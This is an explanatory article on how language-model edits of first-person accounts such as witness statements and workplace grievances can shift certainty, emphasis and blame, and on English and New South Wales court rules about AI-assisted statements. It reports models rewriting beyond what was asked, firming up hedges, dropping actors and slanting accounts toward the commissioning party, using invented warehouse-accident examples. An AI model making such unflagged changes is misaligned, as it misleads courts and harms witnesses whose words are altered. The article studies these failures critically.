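# How language models change first-person accounts when they edit them for an interested party

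## What an edit on someone's behalf can change

People often use large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to work on existing text. The research institute Harvard D3 summarises a 2025 study of ChatGPT use in which writing made up 40% of work-related messages, and about two-thirds of those were requests to edit, critique or summarise text. Some of the text people submit is an account, meaning a first-person description of events by someone who took part in them or saw them, such as a workplace grievance, a witness statement or an accident report. Other people then use these accounts to decide who pays or who keeps a job. The commissioning party, meaning the person or body that asks for the edit, often has an interest in that decision, and may or may not be the person whose account it is.

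No one yet seems to have directly tested whether a language model's edits shift the meaning of a first-person account, and whether they shift it in favour of whoever asked for them. Such an experiment would have a model edit the same person's testimony for each side in turn. Researchers have mostly studied related tasks, such as rewriting essays, scientific findings, court decisions and news.

Take an invented example. After an accident, a warehouse worker writes:

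> I think the forklift was going too fast. Dave reversed it into the shelf and the boxes came down on me. I might have stepped over the yellow line, I'm not sure.

The employer asks a language model to tidy this up and gets back:

> I stepped over the yellow line. As the forklift was reversing, the shelf was struck and boxes fell.

The worker began with the forklift and mentioned the yellow line last, almost as an afterthought, but the edited version opens with the line. Readers tend to assume events happened in the order they are told, so although the worker never said when the step happened, it now seems to come before the collision and perhaps to have something to do with it.

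The edit cut the worker's uncertain remark about speed, which counted against the employer. It kept another uncertain statement, which counted against the worker, but removed the doubt. An editor could defend the cut because "I think" marks the remark as an opinion and an accident report should stick to facts, but the worker was also unsure about the statement that stayed in.

That lost doubt is probably the most serious change. A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as uncertain, and the worker used two about the yellow line, "might have" and "I'm not sure". In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) suggests looking for a situation that the source permits and the rewrite rules out. Here, the edit rules out the possibility that the worker stood behind the line the whole time, which the original left open.

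In the original, Dave reversed the forklift into the shelf. In the edit, the forklift reverses with no mention of a driver, the shelf "was struck" with no mention of what struck it, and the word "as" links the two events only in time. The edit also cuts "on me", which leaves out that the boxes fell on the worker. The injured worker is now the only person who does anything in the statement.

The edited version adds one event, the step over the line, which the worker had raised only as a possibility. The original also says that the forklift reversed, something hit the shelf, and boxes fell. A reader checking the edited version for invented details would object to one of its two sentences, and automatic measures have other problems with texts like this.

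An edit can change an account's emphasis, certainty or blame. Emphasis is what the text includes, what it puts first and how much room it gives to each thing. Certainty is how certain its claims sound. Blame is who did what to whom, and what caused what, according to the account. One cut can affect more than one of these. Removing the remark about speed leaves less about the forklift and also removes any hint that somebody drove badly.

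In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) define certainty distortion as a change in expressed certainty during a rewrite intended to preserve meaning, and they treat it separately from whether the claim is true. If the warehouse worker really did step over the line, the edited sentence would be true but still unfaithful, because faithfulness depends on how well a rewrite matches its source.

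The closest work on blame is *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (Park, Yang and Vaniushkina, 2026), which had models retell about 2,000 news articles. It uses the term "accountability distortion" for a change in who did what to whom. One type, the Vanishing Actor, turns "The army burned the village" into "the village burned". Another, Causal Fading, turns "died from the shelling" into a statement that there was shelling and there were deaths. Dave's disappearance is an example of the Vanishing Actor, and the loose "as" is close to Causal Fading. Both types remove information, so nothing left in the text contradicts the source. Neither requires the passive voice. "As the forklift reversed, the shelf gave way" is active and still omits Dave. The retold stories had fewer passives than the original articles, but they lost their actors far more often than plain summaries did.

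### How a language model rewrites a passage

A human copy editor marks up the author's page, and whatever the editor leaves alone stays as it was. A language model in an ordinary chat instead takes in the instruction and the original together, then writes a new passage one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes which tokens are likely to come next, given the instruction, the original and what it has written so far. Diab (2026) points out in *Reviser* that such a model cannot go back and change its text, so a mistake "can only be followed by more text".

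The model wrote the tidied statement out again instead of deleting words from the original. It reproduced "yellow line" but left out "I'm not sure". A word processor can compare the two texts afterwards and colour the differences, but somebody has to think of running the comparison.

The instruction is only one influence on the model's wording. The model was also trained on a huge amount of text, presumably including accident reports, which favour short impersonal sentences. Context matters too, since a company's assistant may have a standing instruction that names the company, or the employer may have mentioned the insurer earlier in the conversation. Telling a model whom it is working for, so that it adapts its text, is called role conditioning, and it can happen unintentionally.

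A request to "tidy this up" leaves many of the editing decisions to the model's training and the context, and so do narrower instructions. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, reports that models simply asked to correct grammatical errors also swap synonyms and rephrase correct clauses. It attributes this partly to the request, which sets a goal without specifying which changes are acceptable. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, found that even strong models such as GPT-5.5 rewrote more computer code than they needed to fix a bug. Adding an instruction to preserve the original cut the average excess by about a third. Testimony, unlike code, has no known smallest repair, so this result only hints that asking for restraint would help a witness somewhat.

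Rewriting a passage from scratch makes such changes possible but not inevitable. Diab built an experimental editor that starts with the original text and moves a cursor around it, inserting and deleting, so any text it doesn't touch stays the same. This editor got a higher general editing score than a matched model that rewrote from scratch, but the rewriting model was, surprisingly, better at leaving correct text alone. Both models were tiny, with at most 300 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

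Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) ran a comparable test with full-size models in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. In their main experiment, 19 models returned whole modified documents. Four of the models also worked with tools that permit targeted changes, and scored 6 points lower on average with them after twenty consecutive edits. The tool set-up was basic, and the models often used it to write out whole files anyway. After only two edits, the best models tested (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since superseded) scored between 94% and 97% on recovering the original document. The errors were few, but severe enough that a handful could distort a three-sentence account, and nothing in the output drew attention to them.

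### Drift with and without a client

Drift is a change of meaning introduced by an edit that was meant to preserve it. Suppose the worker's solicitor had asked the same model to tidy the same statement and had received this version, also invented: "Dave was driving the forklift too fast. He reversed it into the shelf and the boxes came down on me." The yellow line and "I think" are gone, and the statement now begins with Dave. The difference between this version and the employer's is an example of party-dependent drift, which changes direction depending on who commissions the edit.

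Suppose instead that the solicitor had received the same text as the employer. Then the model would be leaving out drivers and firming up doubts regardless of whom it was editing for. Someone who has only the employer's version cannot tell whether the drift depends on the recipient, however bad that version looks. Finding out requires at least one more edit of the same account, for someone else. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) uses a similar design on 200 Swiss court decisions. Models summarise each decision for different legal roles, and also with no role as a neutral comparison. That comparison is not quite neutral, since an edit for nobody has drift of its own.

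Belem and colleagues named no party in their instructions, yet most of the five models they tested were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a text as to lower it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had three companies' models revise student essays. The models all moved the essays in a common direction, while the students' own revisions were smaller and went in different directions. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) is the closest of these studies to first-person accounts because it covers personal narratives. Rewriting made phrases such as "I saw" and "I walked" less frequent, along with the connectives that tie causes to effects.

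Constant drift can still help one side, because the two sides' texts contain different things for the edit to change. If a model firms up every hedge, a witness who hedges only about their own possible fault ends up confessing to it, while a witness who never hedges is unaffected. In the warehouse example, the worker would gain a firm claim about the speed but also make a firm admission about the line. If a model removes mentions of who acted, Dave and the employer benefit. But if the worker had written "I left the pallet in the aisle", the same edit would produce "there was a pallet in the aisle", which would benefit the worker. Over many cases, which side benefits more depends on who usually writes the account. In accident reports and harassment complaints, that is often the injured person.

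The news retellings fit this reasoning. Park and colleagues found that about two in three accountability distortions reduced the perpetrator's responsibility, counting only those that concerned the perpetrator and had a clear direction. They also found that narrators with no part in the event were among the most lenient. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) reports a similar pattern in hostile messages. An automatic reader could separate the messages by toxicity before the small model Llama-3.1-8B polished them, but afterwards its readings for the three most toxic fifths were nearly the same. The model polished all the messages in the same way, and the people who had written the most toxic ones benefited most.

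### Who asks, and for what

Often the person who wrote the account asks for the edit. UK employers now commonly complain about employees using AI to write grievances. Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom* reports a survey of 501 employers by the insurance and consulting firm Gallagher. Of those seeing more bullying, harassment or discrimination disputes, 33% named AI-drafted complaints as a factor. *Over half of UK businesses suspect AI is behind employee complaints* reports a survey by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, in which 60% of HR managers suspected AI in at least one grievance, and 52% said such grievances were harder to resolve, citing legalistic language and a lack of personal context. In *Strategies for managing the use of AI in employee disputes*, Gordon (2026) recalls that employees' submissions used to be generally short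 and factual, and finds that they are now long and often light on factual detail.

All this comes from employers and the firms that advise them. Their suspicion that a language model edited a grievance is weak evidence that one did, and none of these sources compares a finished grievance with what the employee first wrote. But if their description is right, employees can weaken their own grievances by having a model edit them. "Dave reversed it into the shelf" might become "the company failed to ensure the safe operation of vehicles", which sounds more formidable but omits the one thing the worker saw.

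An opponent or an institution may also do the editing. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes managers pasting investigation notes and draft outcomes into AI tools, and advises employers to test whether witness evidence reflects the witness's own knowledge and to keep a record of how drafts were produced. A hospital in Singapore shows why that record matters. Nursing supervisors there dictate their findings about falls and medication errors, a model turns the speech into a structured draft, and the supervisor checks it. Teo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports*, compared 75 of these reports with 75 older ones and found the new ones more complete, scoring 13.6 on a checklist against 11.8. The supervisors had chosen to use the tool, so some of the gain may be theirs. The reviewers could not rate accuracy because the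 system kept no recording or transcript to compare with the report, and they rated fairness and balance from the finished text alone. The tidied forklift statement might score well on that basis, since it is calm and blames only the person who supposedly wrote it.

A representative, such as a solicitor or a union official, may edit the account for the worker who wrote it. Their interests mostly coincide, but the representative wants a statement that will win the case, and the worker will have to answer questions about it. If the edited statement describes Dave as driving "too fast" and leaves out "I think", the other side will ask how fast, and the worker doesn't know. Courts limit how far a lawyer may rephrase a witness's evidence, partly for this reason.

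Slant is drift that helps one party to a dispute, and it can occur whether or not anyone requests it. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models as legal decision tools, includes a clear example of such a request in its prompt, which instructs the model to make the strongest argument it can for a named party while staying honest and faithful to the facts. This isn't deceptive, because the reader knows that the output is an argument and which party it supports. An employer could give a model much the same instruction for editing the worker's statement, but the result would still be in the first person, and an insurer would take it for the worker's own account.

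AI developers' rules give the worker limited protection here. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presents the company's rules for how its models should behave. By default, the models should not steer users in pursuit of an agenda, though users and developers can override most of the guidelines. But in the warehouse case, the user is the employer, and the worker takes no part in the conversation.

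Many real requests will fall between a neutral tidy and open advocacy. "Take out the speculation" sounds even-handed, and an even-handed model would remove both the speed and the yellow line, since the worker was unsure of both. If the model removes only the speed, it slants the account in a way nobody asked for.

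## Witness statements: lawyers' drafting and court rules on AI

Police officers and solicitors were writing up other people's accounts long before language models could, and they changed those accounts in the process. A fair test compares an AI edit with the statement a professional would have written from the same material, so it helps to know how good professionals' statements were.

Lamb, Orbach and colleagues (2000), in *Accuracy of Investigators' Verbatim Notes of Their Forensic Interviews*, compared recordings of 20 interviews with alleged victims of child abuse against the interviewers' supposedly word-for-word notes. The notes left out a quarter of the details the children gave about the incident and more than half of what the interviewers had said. The interviewers also tended to attribute the children's answers to questions that were more open than the ones they had asked. This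 makes the answers look more spontaneous, which reflects well on the interviewer.

*From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* (Milne, Nunan and colleagues, 2022) compared 15 transcribed interviews from real investigations with the statements officers then wrote. The officers had omitted some information, distorted some, and added things the witnesses hadn't mentioned in the interviews. Every witness had signed the statement as accurate, so reading and signing it did little to catch these changes.

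Both samples are tiny and come from police work, where the officer has no client, though an officer who already suspects somebody is not entirely neutral. Evidence about solicitors is weaker, probably because their interviews with their own side's witnesses are usually confidential. An English working group on witness evidence surveyed lawyers and judges in 2018 and reported in December 2019. According to Mondaq's summary, lawyers draft the statement, the witness reviews successive redrafts, and the witness's memory can become corrupted in the process. Hausfeld's *The witness evidence Working Group's Final Report* adds that a statement may contain an "aspirational" version of what the witness can recall. The survey gives no error rate, but it shows that lawyers and judges already distrusted witness statements before ChatGPT existed.

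### Why English courts want the witness's own words

In an English civil trial, a witness's written statement normally replaces their evidence in chief, the answers they would give to questions from the side that called them. If they gave that evidence aloud, the lawyer generally could not ask leading questions, which suggest the answer, but a solicitor drafting the statement is free to suggest answers. The judge may not hear the witness speak freely until the other side cross-examines them, when the statement is already in evidence.

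Practice Direction 57AC is the strictest English attempt to keep witness statements in the witness's own words. It supplements the civil procedure rules and covers trial statements signed since 6 April 2021 in the Business and Property Courts, the part of the High Court that hears commercial and property disputes. The witness must sign a confirmation that the statement sets out "only my personal knowledge and recollection, in my own words" and that nobody encouraged them to include anything that isn't their own account. If the witness's side has a lawyer, the lawyer signs a separate certificate of compliance. A court can strike out a statement that breaks the rules, order a new draft, impose costs or make the witness give the evidence orally.

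The direction is based on the view, set out in its appendix, that memory is fluid and that outside influences can alter it, with or without the person noticing. Some judges had gone further. Bar News' *Report of the Witness Evidence Working Group in the UK* quotes Mr Justice Leggatt's advice in a 2013 banking case, *Gestmin v Credit Suisse*, that judges in commercial trials should place "little if any reliance at all" on recollections of meetings and conversations. The direction instead aims to protect whatever memory there is by keeping the number of drafts low, because repeatedly revisiting a draft "may corrupt rather than improve recollection".

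Lawyers may still take primary responsibility for the drafting, as long as the content doesn't go beyond their notes of what the witness told them. They should make those notes at or after an interview with mostly open questions, and keep them. They should ask the witness non-leading questions about any gaps in the story and avoid "proposing content for approval, amendment or rejection by the witness". A language model that smooths over a gap and returns a finished paragraph is more or less proposing content in this way.

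On important disputed facts, the witness should also state in their own words how well they remember. By that standard, an edit that deletes "I'm not sure" removes part of the evidence.

An injury claim like the warehouse worker's would normally fall outside the direction, though. Under the looser general English rule, the statement must be in the witness's own words "if practicable", and the lawyer doesn't have to certify anything about how they prepared it.

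### Godwin v Godwin

In April 2026, a High Court judge in Leeds had to decide how much to trust statements prepared with the help of ChatGPT in *Godwin v Godwin*, a dispute between two brothers over how to lay their father's body to rest. Doughty Street Chambers' *The dangers of using AI to assist with witness statements* notes that neither brother had a lawyer.

The defendant and his former wife, who gave evidence for him, had both used the tool. According to the law firm CMS, their statements mentioned limited help from a "digital assistant" with grammar, spelling and presentation, and the assistant turned out to be ChatGPT. Both said they had written a first draft themselves and then uploaded it.

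That might well have been true, but the court couldn't check. Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* reports that the original drafts were missing, which made it hard to test what the tool had changed. The judge, HHJ Klein, wrote of having to approach the parties' evidence "cautiously". Mishcon de Reya's *Godwin v Godwin* (2026) reports that the court gave the statements less weight because it was not satisfied that they were in the witnesses' own words. The court ordered a burial in England.

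None of these summaries mentions a sentence that ChatGPT was shown to have changed. Without that proof, the judge could not tell whether the tool had only corrected punctuation, in which case the witnesses lost credibility for no reason, or had made a doubtful memory sound more certain. In the second case, the judge could not identify the altered sentence and so had to give less weight to the statement as a whole.

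### The New South Wales ban

New South Wales already had a much blunter rule. The state Supreme Court's practice note SC Gen 23 bars anyone from using generative AI to produce the content of a witness statement, an affidavit (a sworn written statement) or a character reference. The note also forbids using it for "altering, embellishing, strengthening or diluting or otherwise rephrasing a witness's evidence". Each document must disclose that generative AI was not used in any of these ways. The court first issued the note in November 2024, and an amended version took effect on 3 February 2025. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) reproduces the text and adopts it for that court too.

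The list covers most of what can go wrong in the warehouse example. Changing "I might have stepped over the yellow line" to "I stepped over the yellow line" strengthens the evidence. Removing the mention of Dave on the forklift alters it, and arguably dilutes it. The last item, rephrasing, matters most because it applies even if the meaning stays the same. To enforce it, a court only needs to know that a model did the rewording, and needn't decide whether "the boxes fell" means something different from "the boxes came down on me".

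The rule for affidavits took longer to settle. In February 2025, changes to the state's civil procedure rules introduced rule 35.3B, which restricted AI-generated content in affidavits but didn't include the list. In August, the Uniform Rules Committee's *Uniform Civil Procedure (Amendment No 106) Rule 2025* (2025) added the words "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing a deponent's evidence" (the deponent is the person who swears the affidavit). The NSW Bar Association's *Amendment to the Uniform Civil Procedure Rules* (2025) explains that this brought affidavits into line with witness statements. It also says that, under the revised standard forms, people disclosing whether AI helped produce the attachments to their evidence now answer only for what they know.

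The ban has two weaknesses. The practice note exempts technology that "merely corrects spelling or grammar", along with transcription, translation and formatting, provided that it doesn't generate substantive content. Research on overcorrection suggests that a chatbot asked to correct grammar may do more than that, so users can wrongly believe that the exemption covers them. The note also allows lawyers to use AI to summarise documents and transcripts, and for work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting a statement. This seems to let a lawyer have a model summarise an interview transcript and then write the statement by hand from the summary. If the summary left out the witness's "I think", the statement would leave it out too.

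Neilson (2024), in *'Not a substitute'*, reports that lawyers who break the ban could face contempt proceedings and that the court will throw out the material. Chief Justice Andrew Bell applied the ban even to closed models that law firms had built for themselves, despite objections. He later reopened the question in *Statement regarding use of Gen AI* (Bell, 2025), which invited lawyers to comment on the practice note by 18 December 2025. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still listed the note as under review on 9 June 2026. By then the state's Local Court, its Land and Environment Court and several tribunals had also adopted it.

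Other Australian courts have taken a different approach. In May, for example, the Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) issued a practice note that lets people use AI to prepare court documents if they meet the note's conditions.

### The Civil Justice Council's declaration

The Civil Justice Council advises the government and the judges on civil procedure in England and Wales. In February 2026 its working group, chaired by Sir Colin Birss, opened a consultation on whether lawyers' use of AI needed new rules. The council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) proposed no new rules for most documents. A statement of case (a written outline of a party's claim or defence) or a written legal argument would need no new rules if a lawyer put their name to it.

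The working group treated trial witness statements as an exception and proposed a declaration that AI had not been used to generate their content, "including by way of altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". The same five verbs appear in the New South Wales practice note, which the report discusses. "Administrative uses" would be exempt, including correcting spelling or grammar, transcription, accessibility software and formatting.

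The consultation paper is not quite consistent about grammar. It lists grammar correction among the harmless uses of AI, but later concludes that a lawyer who used AI to improve the grammar or find a better way of putting what the witness said would seem to go beyond what Practice Direction 57AC permits. Perhaps the first passage refers to light proofreading and the second to rewriting, but the same request to a chatbot can produce either.

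In July the working group published an update on the responses. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* reports a fear that AI tools might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence". For legal arguments and similar documents, the group thought lawyers' existing professional duties were sufficient.

The final report, published in late October 2026, made 15 recommendations. It kept the declaration but changed the wording. A witness of fact, who describes what they saw or did rather than giving an expert opinion, would have to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the statement's "substantive content" (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"*, 2026). The working group stressed that it was concerned with the result of using AI, whatever the tool. Carolino (2026) notes in *Report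 addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* that the declaration therefore wouldn't bar any particular program.

Statements that lawyers prepare and sign themselves would be exempt, unless the lawyer is giving evidence as a witness of fact. The group rejected both a general duty on lawyers to name the AI tools they use and a requirement to ask the court's permission.

These are still recommendations. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* explains that the Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to bring in a new practice direction. People without lawyers, such as the Godwins, were outside the working group's remit, but the report recommended that the council and the rule committee look at guidance for them "as a matter of urgency".

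The change of wording matters because the October version is about what the AI did to the content, and a witness can't answer that truthfully without having compared the text before and after the AI edited it. The February version was about what somebody used AI for, and people generally know what they asked a chatbot to do.

### The case for a rule and the case against

Supporters of a ban or a declaration mostly argue that a witness statement has value only if it comes from somebody who was there. A legal argument, by contrast, is openly the lawyer's work, and the other side can answer it on its merits. The Law Society of NSW's *Supreme Court AI guidance to safeguard justice* backs the New South Wales practice note partly because AI could contaminate statements with material that isn't properly in evidence. Another argument for a flat ban is that witnesses and lawyers can follow it without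 judging whether a rewording is harmless.

The existing rules seem adequate only when the court finds out that AI was used. The White Book, the standard commentary on English civil procedure, takes the view that the "own words" requirement generally appears to preclude drafting a statement with generative AI. In *Godwin*, the judge discounted two AI-assisted statements without any of the new rules, but the witnesses had mentioned the AI themselves. A lawyer's duty not to mislead the court doesn't help much either if the lawyer hasn't noticed what the AI changed.

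Lawyers have also complained that the meaning of "influenced" is unclear. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports concern that it could cover even routine preparation and research. Suppose the warehouse worker asks a chatbot what the yellow lines on a warehouse floor are for, and it explains that they separate pedestrians from vehicles. The worker then writes the whole statement by hand, but now gives the line its own paragraph. The chatbot has influenced the statement's emphasis, though it wrote none of the text. A strict reading would require the worker to disclose this, while a loose one might not require disclosure even if a model had reworded every sentence. In February, an expert quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Consultation opens over AI use in English litigation* had called for precision.

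The objection about access to justice is harder to answer. Some people write badly, or are writing in their second or third language, and can't afford a solicitor to help. If a well-off witness may have a lawyer draft the entire statement, it seems unfair to stop a poor one from using a chatbot. The Civil Justice Council's consultation paper accepts that AI could help people without lawyers get justice and that discouraging this use would be undesirable.

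The rules offer some help. Under Practice Direction 57AC, witnesses can use any language they speak well enough to give evidence in, including their first language, and the New South Wales practice note exempts translation. The English proposals exempt accessibility software. But these provisions do little for someone who speaks English well and can't write it. The best option for such a witness may be to record themselves speaking and have software transcribe it, which both sets of exemptions allow. The transcript would be messy, with plenty of "I think", but it would be in the witness's own words.

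### Could a declaration reveal a change the witness missed?

Suppose the warehouse worker is making a claim without a lawyer, and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar and nothing else. The original put the crash first and ended with "I might have stepped over the yellow line, I'm not sure." Here is an invented reply:

> I think the forklift was going too fast. I may have stepped over the yellow line when Dave reversed it into the shelf, and the boxes came down on me.

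The edited version adds the word "when", which makes the worker's possible step coincide with the crash. That timing would suit an employer who wants to blame the worker. The edit is easy to miss because Dave is still driving, the worker is still unsure about the line, and the boxes still land on somebody.

The worker reads it, finds nothing wrong and signs. For the New South Wales disclosure, they would reason that they had only corrected the grammar, which is allowed. For the declaration from the final English report, they would reason that the chatbot hadn't influenced the substance, because the statement still reads like their story. They would be sincere in both cases but, on a careful reading, wrong. The court would receive a changed account with a declaration that raises no concerns, and might trust the account more because of the declaration.

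The problem could get worse before trial. The worker might reread the statement several times, and the theory of memory behind Practice Direction 57AC suggests they could come to remember the step and the crash as a single moment. Cross-examination compares the statement with what the witness now remembers, so if the statement has already changed the memory, the two will agree.

A declaration can still be useful in other ways. It may deter people from using a chatbot at all, and it gives the court grounds to punish someone who lies. Practice Direction 57AC requires solicitors to explain its own confirmation to the witness before taking any evidence. If they explain the declaration then too, the witness at least knows not to run the draft through ChatGPT afterwards.

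Asking witnesses how they used AI may not reveal much more. A blog post by julia507, in *AI in the family courts*, describes a 2026 family case, *M v F*, in which a witness had AI help with a statement. The witness reportedly faced long, detailed questioning about how they had used it, and the judge still wasn't entirely clear at the end. The post is a second-hand report of a judgment that wasn't yet fully published, so it should be treated with some caution. But it's easy to believe, because few people could remember which of their sentences a chatbot had reworded months earlier.

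The original text would answer the question much better, because a reader comparing the two versions could find the "when" in a few seconds. The Civil Justice Council's consultation paper comes close to this point when it warns that AI-assisted statements could mislead unless people are required to keep notes or recordings of the interview. But the declaration it proposes doesn't require anyone to produce those records.

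Courts already ask for this kind of record elsewhere. In New South Wales, an expert who has permission to use generative AI must normally attach a record of that use, including any prompts. In England, a witness statement in a foreign language comes with a certified translation, and according to the consultation paper, both the original and the translation should be available for checking. A statement that a chatbot has tidied up is a bit like a translation, but there is no equivalent rule about keeping the original.

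Such a rule would be easy for someone using a chatbot to follow, since the conversation usually contains both the text they pasted in and the text they got back. It would be more awkward for lawyers to follow. Their interview notes would serve the same purpose, and Practice Direction 57AC tells them to keep those notes. But the Direction also preserves legal privilege, which normally allows a party to withhold its lawyers' papers from the other side.

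## Personal stories and student essays rewritten with no party at stake

Models' edits to stories in which nobody has a stake provide a baseline for judging how much of the damage to a worker's statement comes from editing it for the employer.

In *Voice Under Revision*, Tom van Nuenen gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The stories averaged 244 words and included Reddit posts, Facebook confessions, written recollections and transcripts of people talking about their lives. Each model rewrote each story under three different instructions, which were to improve it "while preserving its meaning", to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone", and just to rewrite it. The instructions didn't mention a client, a reader or a purpose.

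Van Nuenen compared the 2,700 rewrites with the originals on 13 features of style. When the prompt asked for improved stories, each feature changed in the same direction for all three models. Words got longer and more varied, and commas increased by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%. The changes were slightly bigger when the instruction left out the word "improve", so a request for better prose doesn't fully explain them.

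Van Nuenen also counted five features that are likely to matter more to a court than whether "can't" becomes "cannot", because they reflect the narrator's relation to the events. The table gives the changes as Cohen's d, the average change divided by the spread of the data. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Feature | Asked to improve | Asked to improve and keep the voice |
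|---|---|---|
| Clauses with verbs of action or perception | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| "I saw", "I walked" and similar | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| "Looking back", "I now realize" and similar | +0.49 | +0.33 |
| "Because", "therefore" and similar | −0.47 | −0.39 |
| Abstract nouns, such as "situation" | +0.58 | +0.14 |

Suppose the warehouse worker had written, "I saw Dave look over his left shoulder. He hit the shelf because it was on his right." A rewrite with all five changes might read, "Looking back, limited visibility was a factor in the collision."

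"I saw" showed how the worker knew. Without it, the worker might be repeating what a colleague said later, which a court would probably trust less. "Because" connected the crash to something Dave did, whereas "a factor in" assigns hardly any blame. The abstract nouns "visibility" and "collision" leave Dave out. "Looking back" blurs what the worker noticed at the time with what they worked out later. It can also sound like regret, which is awkward for an injured person whose employer says they should have been more careful.

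Real rewrites were usually milder than this. The five changes were small to medium on average, so many stories will have changed little in these respects. Van Nuenen counted words and phrases and did not check whether the facts of any story had changed. When the models rewrote the same stories again, the count of connectives was less consistent than the other counts.

One example in the paper shows a change these counts would miss. The writer describes a couple who broke up over the phone, "agreeing that" they had a recurring argument they weren't mature enough to resolve. In GPT-5.4's version, they broke up "because we both knew" about the problem. This edit adds a "because", against the general trend. It also turns something the two people said into something they both knew, although a witness can only guess at what the other person knew.

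### Asking the model to hold back

Instructing the models to preserve the writer's voice reduced the 13 style changes by an average of 32%. Most features still changed in the same direction, but the changes in contractions and sentence length reversed in the GPT and Claude rewrites. The instruction almost completely prevented changes to clauses about action but did little to prevent changes in the use of "because" (see table).

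Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. The style features fit this fairly well, since the instruction roughly halved the increase in emotional words but barely reduced the loss of first-person pronouns. The features in the table fit less well, since the instruction brought back the clauses about action but left most of the added hindsight. A witness can't rely on this instruction to keep "I saw" or "because" in their statement.

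Asking a model to preserve the writer's voice can even backfire. One writer describes scrolling through a chat server and noticing that a stranger had changed their username to something worryingly self-hating. Given this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added "one evening" and "Something inside me shifted." The original passage, as printed in the paper, gives no time of day. Inventing one is harmless in a heartwarming story, but it could undermine an alibi. Claude's rewrites also resembled one another more in style under this instruction than under the plain one.

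A stricter instruction may work better. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* tested the wording "Make MINIMAL, PRECISE edits to fix errors. DO NOT rewrite or paraphrase." on essays by learners of English. With a plain request to fix errors, about 58% of Claude Opus 4.6's changes matched those of human correctors. The strict wording raised this to 70%, but the share of the human corrections that the model made fell from 51% to 31%.

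That trade-off would be bad for a proofreading service but quite good for a witness, since a court can understand a statement despite a spelling mistake. Some of the remaining mismatches were probably harmless too, because there is often more than one way to correct a sentence. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 82% on a separate test when given worked examples, a carefully tuned prompt and fifteen sentences at a time, but few people editing a grievance would go to that much trouble.

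### The student who wrote "perhaps"

Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models' edits with human ones. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students had written essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the original drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They used five instructions: general revision, minimal edits, grammar, completion and expansion.

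The models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% in the general revisions, while the students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any type of word by less than 5%. The most troubling example comes from the grammar instruction, which should have changed the text the least.

One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is an argument for having the cars, but kept the conclusion that America is not ready. The model also made that conclusion firmer by deleting "perhaps" (certainty distortion), then added that America would be unready only "until we can implement them efficiently".

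The reversal may have started as a change of tone. "Perks" and "cons" are informal, and the model replaced them with "benefits" and "drawbacks" but put them in the opposite order. A similar slip in the warehouse statement could turn "I couldn't hear the horn over the radio" into "I couldn't hear the radio over the horn". Both are grammatical and mention the same things, but only the first explains why the worker didn't move.

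The study's claim that even light edits distort meaning needs some qualification. Its prompt for "minimal" edits was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which limits only the essay's length. The large changes it produced are therefore weak evidence of how models edit when asked to make few changes.

The grammar prompt asked for a grammar revision, but in the main runs the model also had the expert's comments, many of them about the argument. These requests conflicted, and the stray remarks in the "perhaps" example may have come from the model following both. Without the comments, the grammar edits by GPT-5 mini and Gemini shifted the meaning only about a third as much, by one automatic measure. Pasting in a statement and asking only for grammar corrections is closer to the runs without comments.

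### A car crash, revised five ways

One of the sample essays opens with something close to an account of a car crash. The student was waiting to celebrate a roommate's birthday when some of the roommate's friends, on their way to join them, swerved on a "windy and slippery road" and hit a tree. The student then says that tiredness, distraction and "perhaps even" alcohol can affect anyone's driving, but doesn't say that any of them contributed to this crash.

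In GPT-5 mini's general revision, the road is "icy", and the causes of the crash include "impaired driving judgment" and "a momentary lapse of attention". The model applied the student's general remarks about driving to a particular driver. If this were a statement to an insurer, it would accuse the driver of something the student never alleged.

The expansion, whose prompt did ask for more detail, goes further with the line "I will never forget how ordinary that trip felt". It describes the mood on the way as "laughing, distracted, in a rush". The student had been waiting at the destination, but this version reads as though they were in the car.

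The grammar edit barely changed the description of the crash, but it added a closing sentence about the writer's misgivings. The student, revising with the same expert comments, kept the description word for word and reworked the argument. People revising their own work know which sentences report something that happened, but a model asked to improve an essay may rewrite those sentences as freely as any others.

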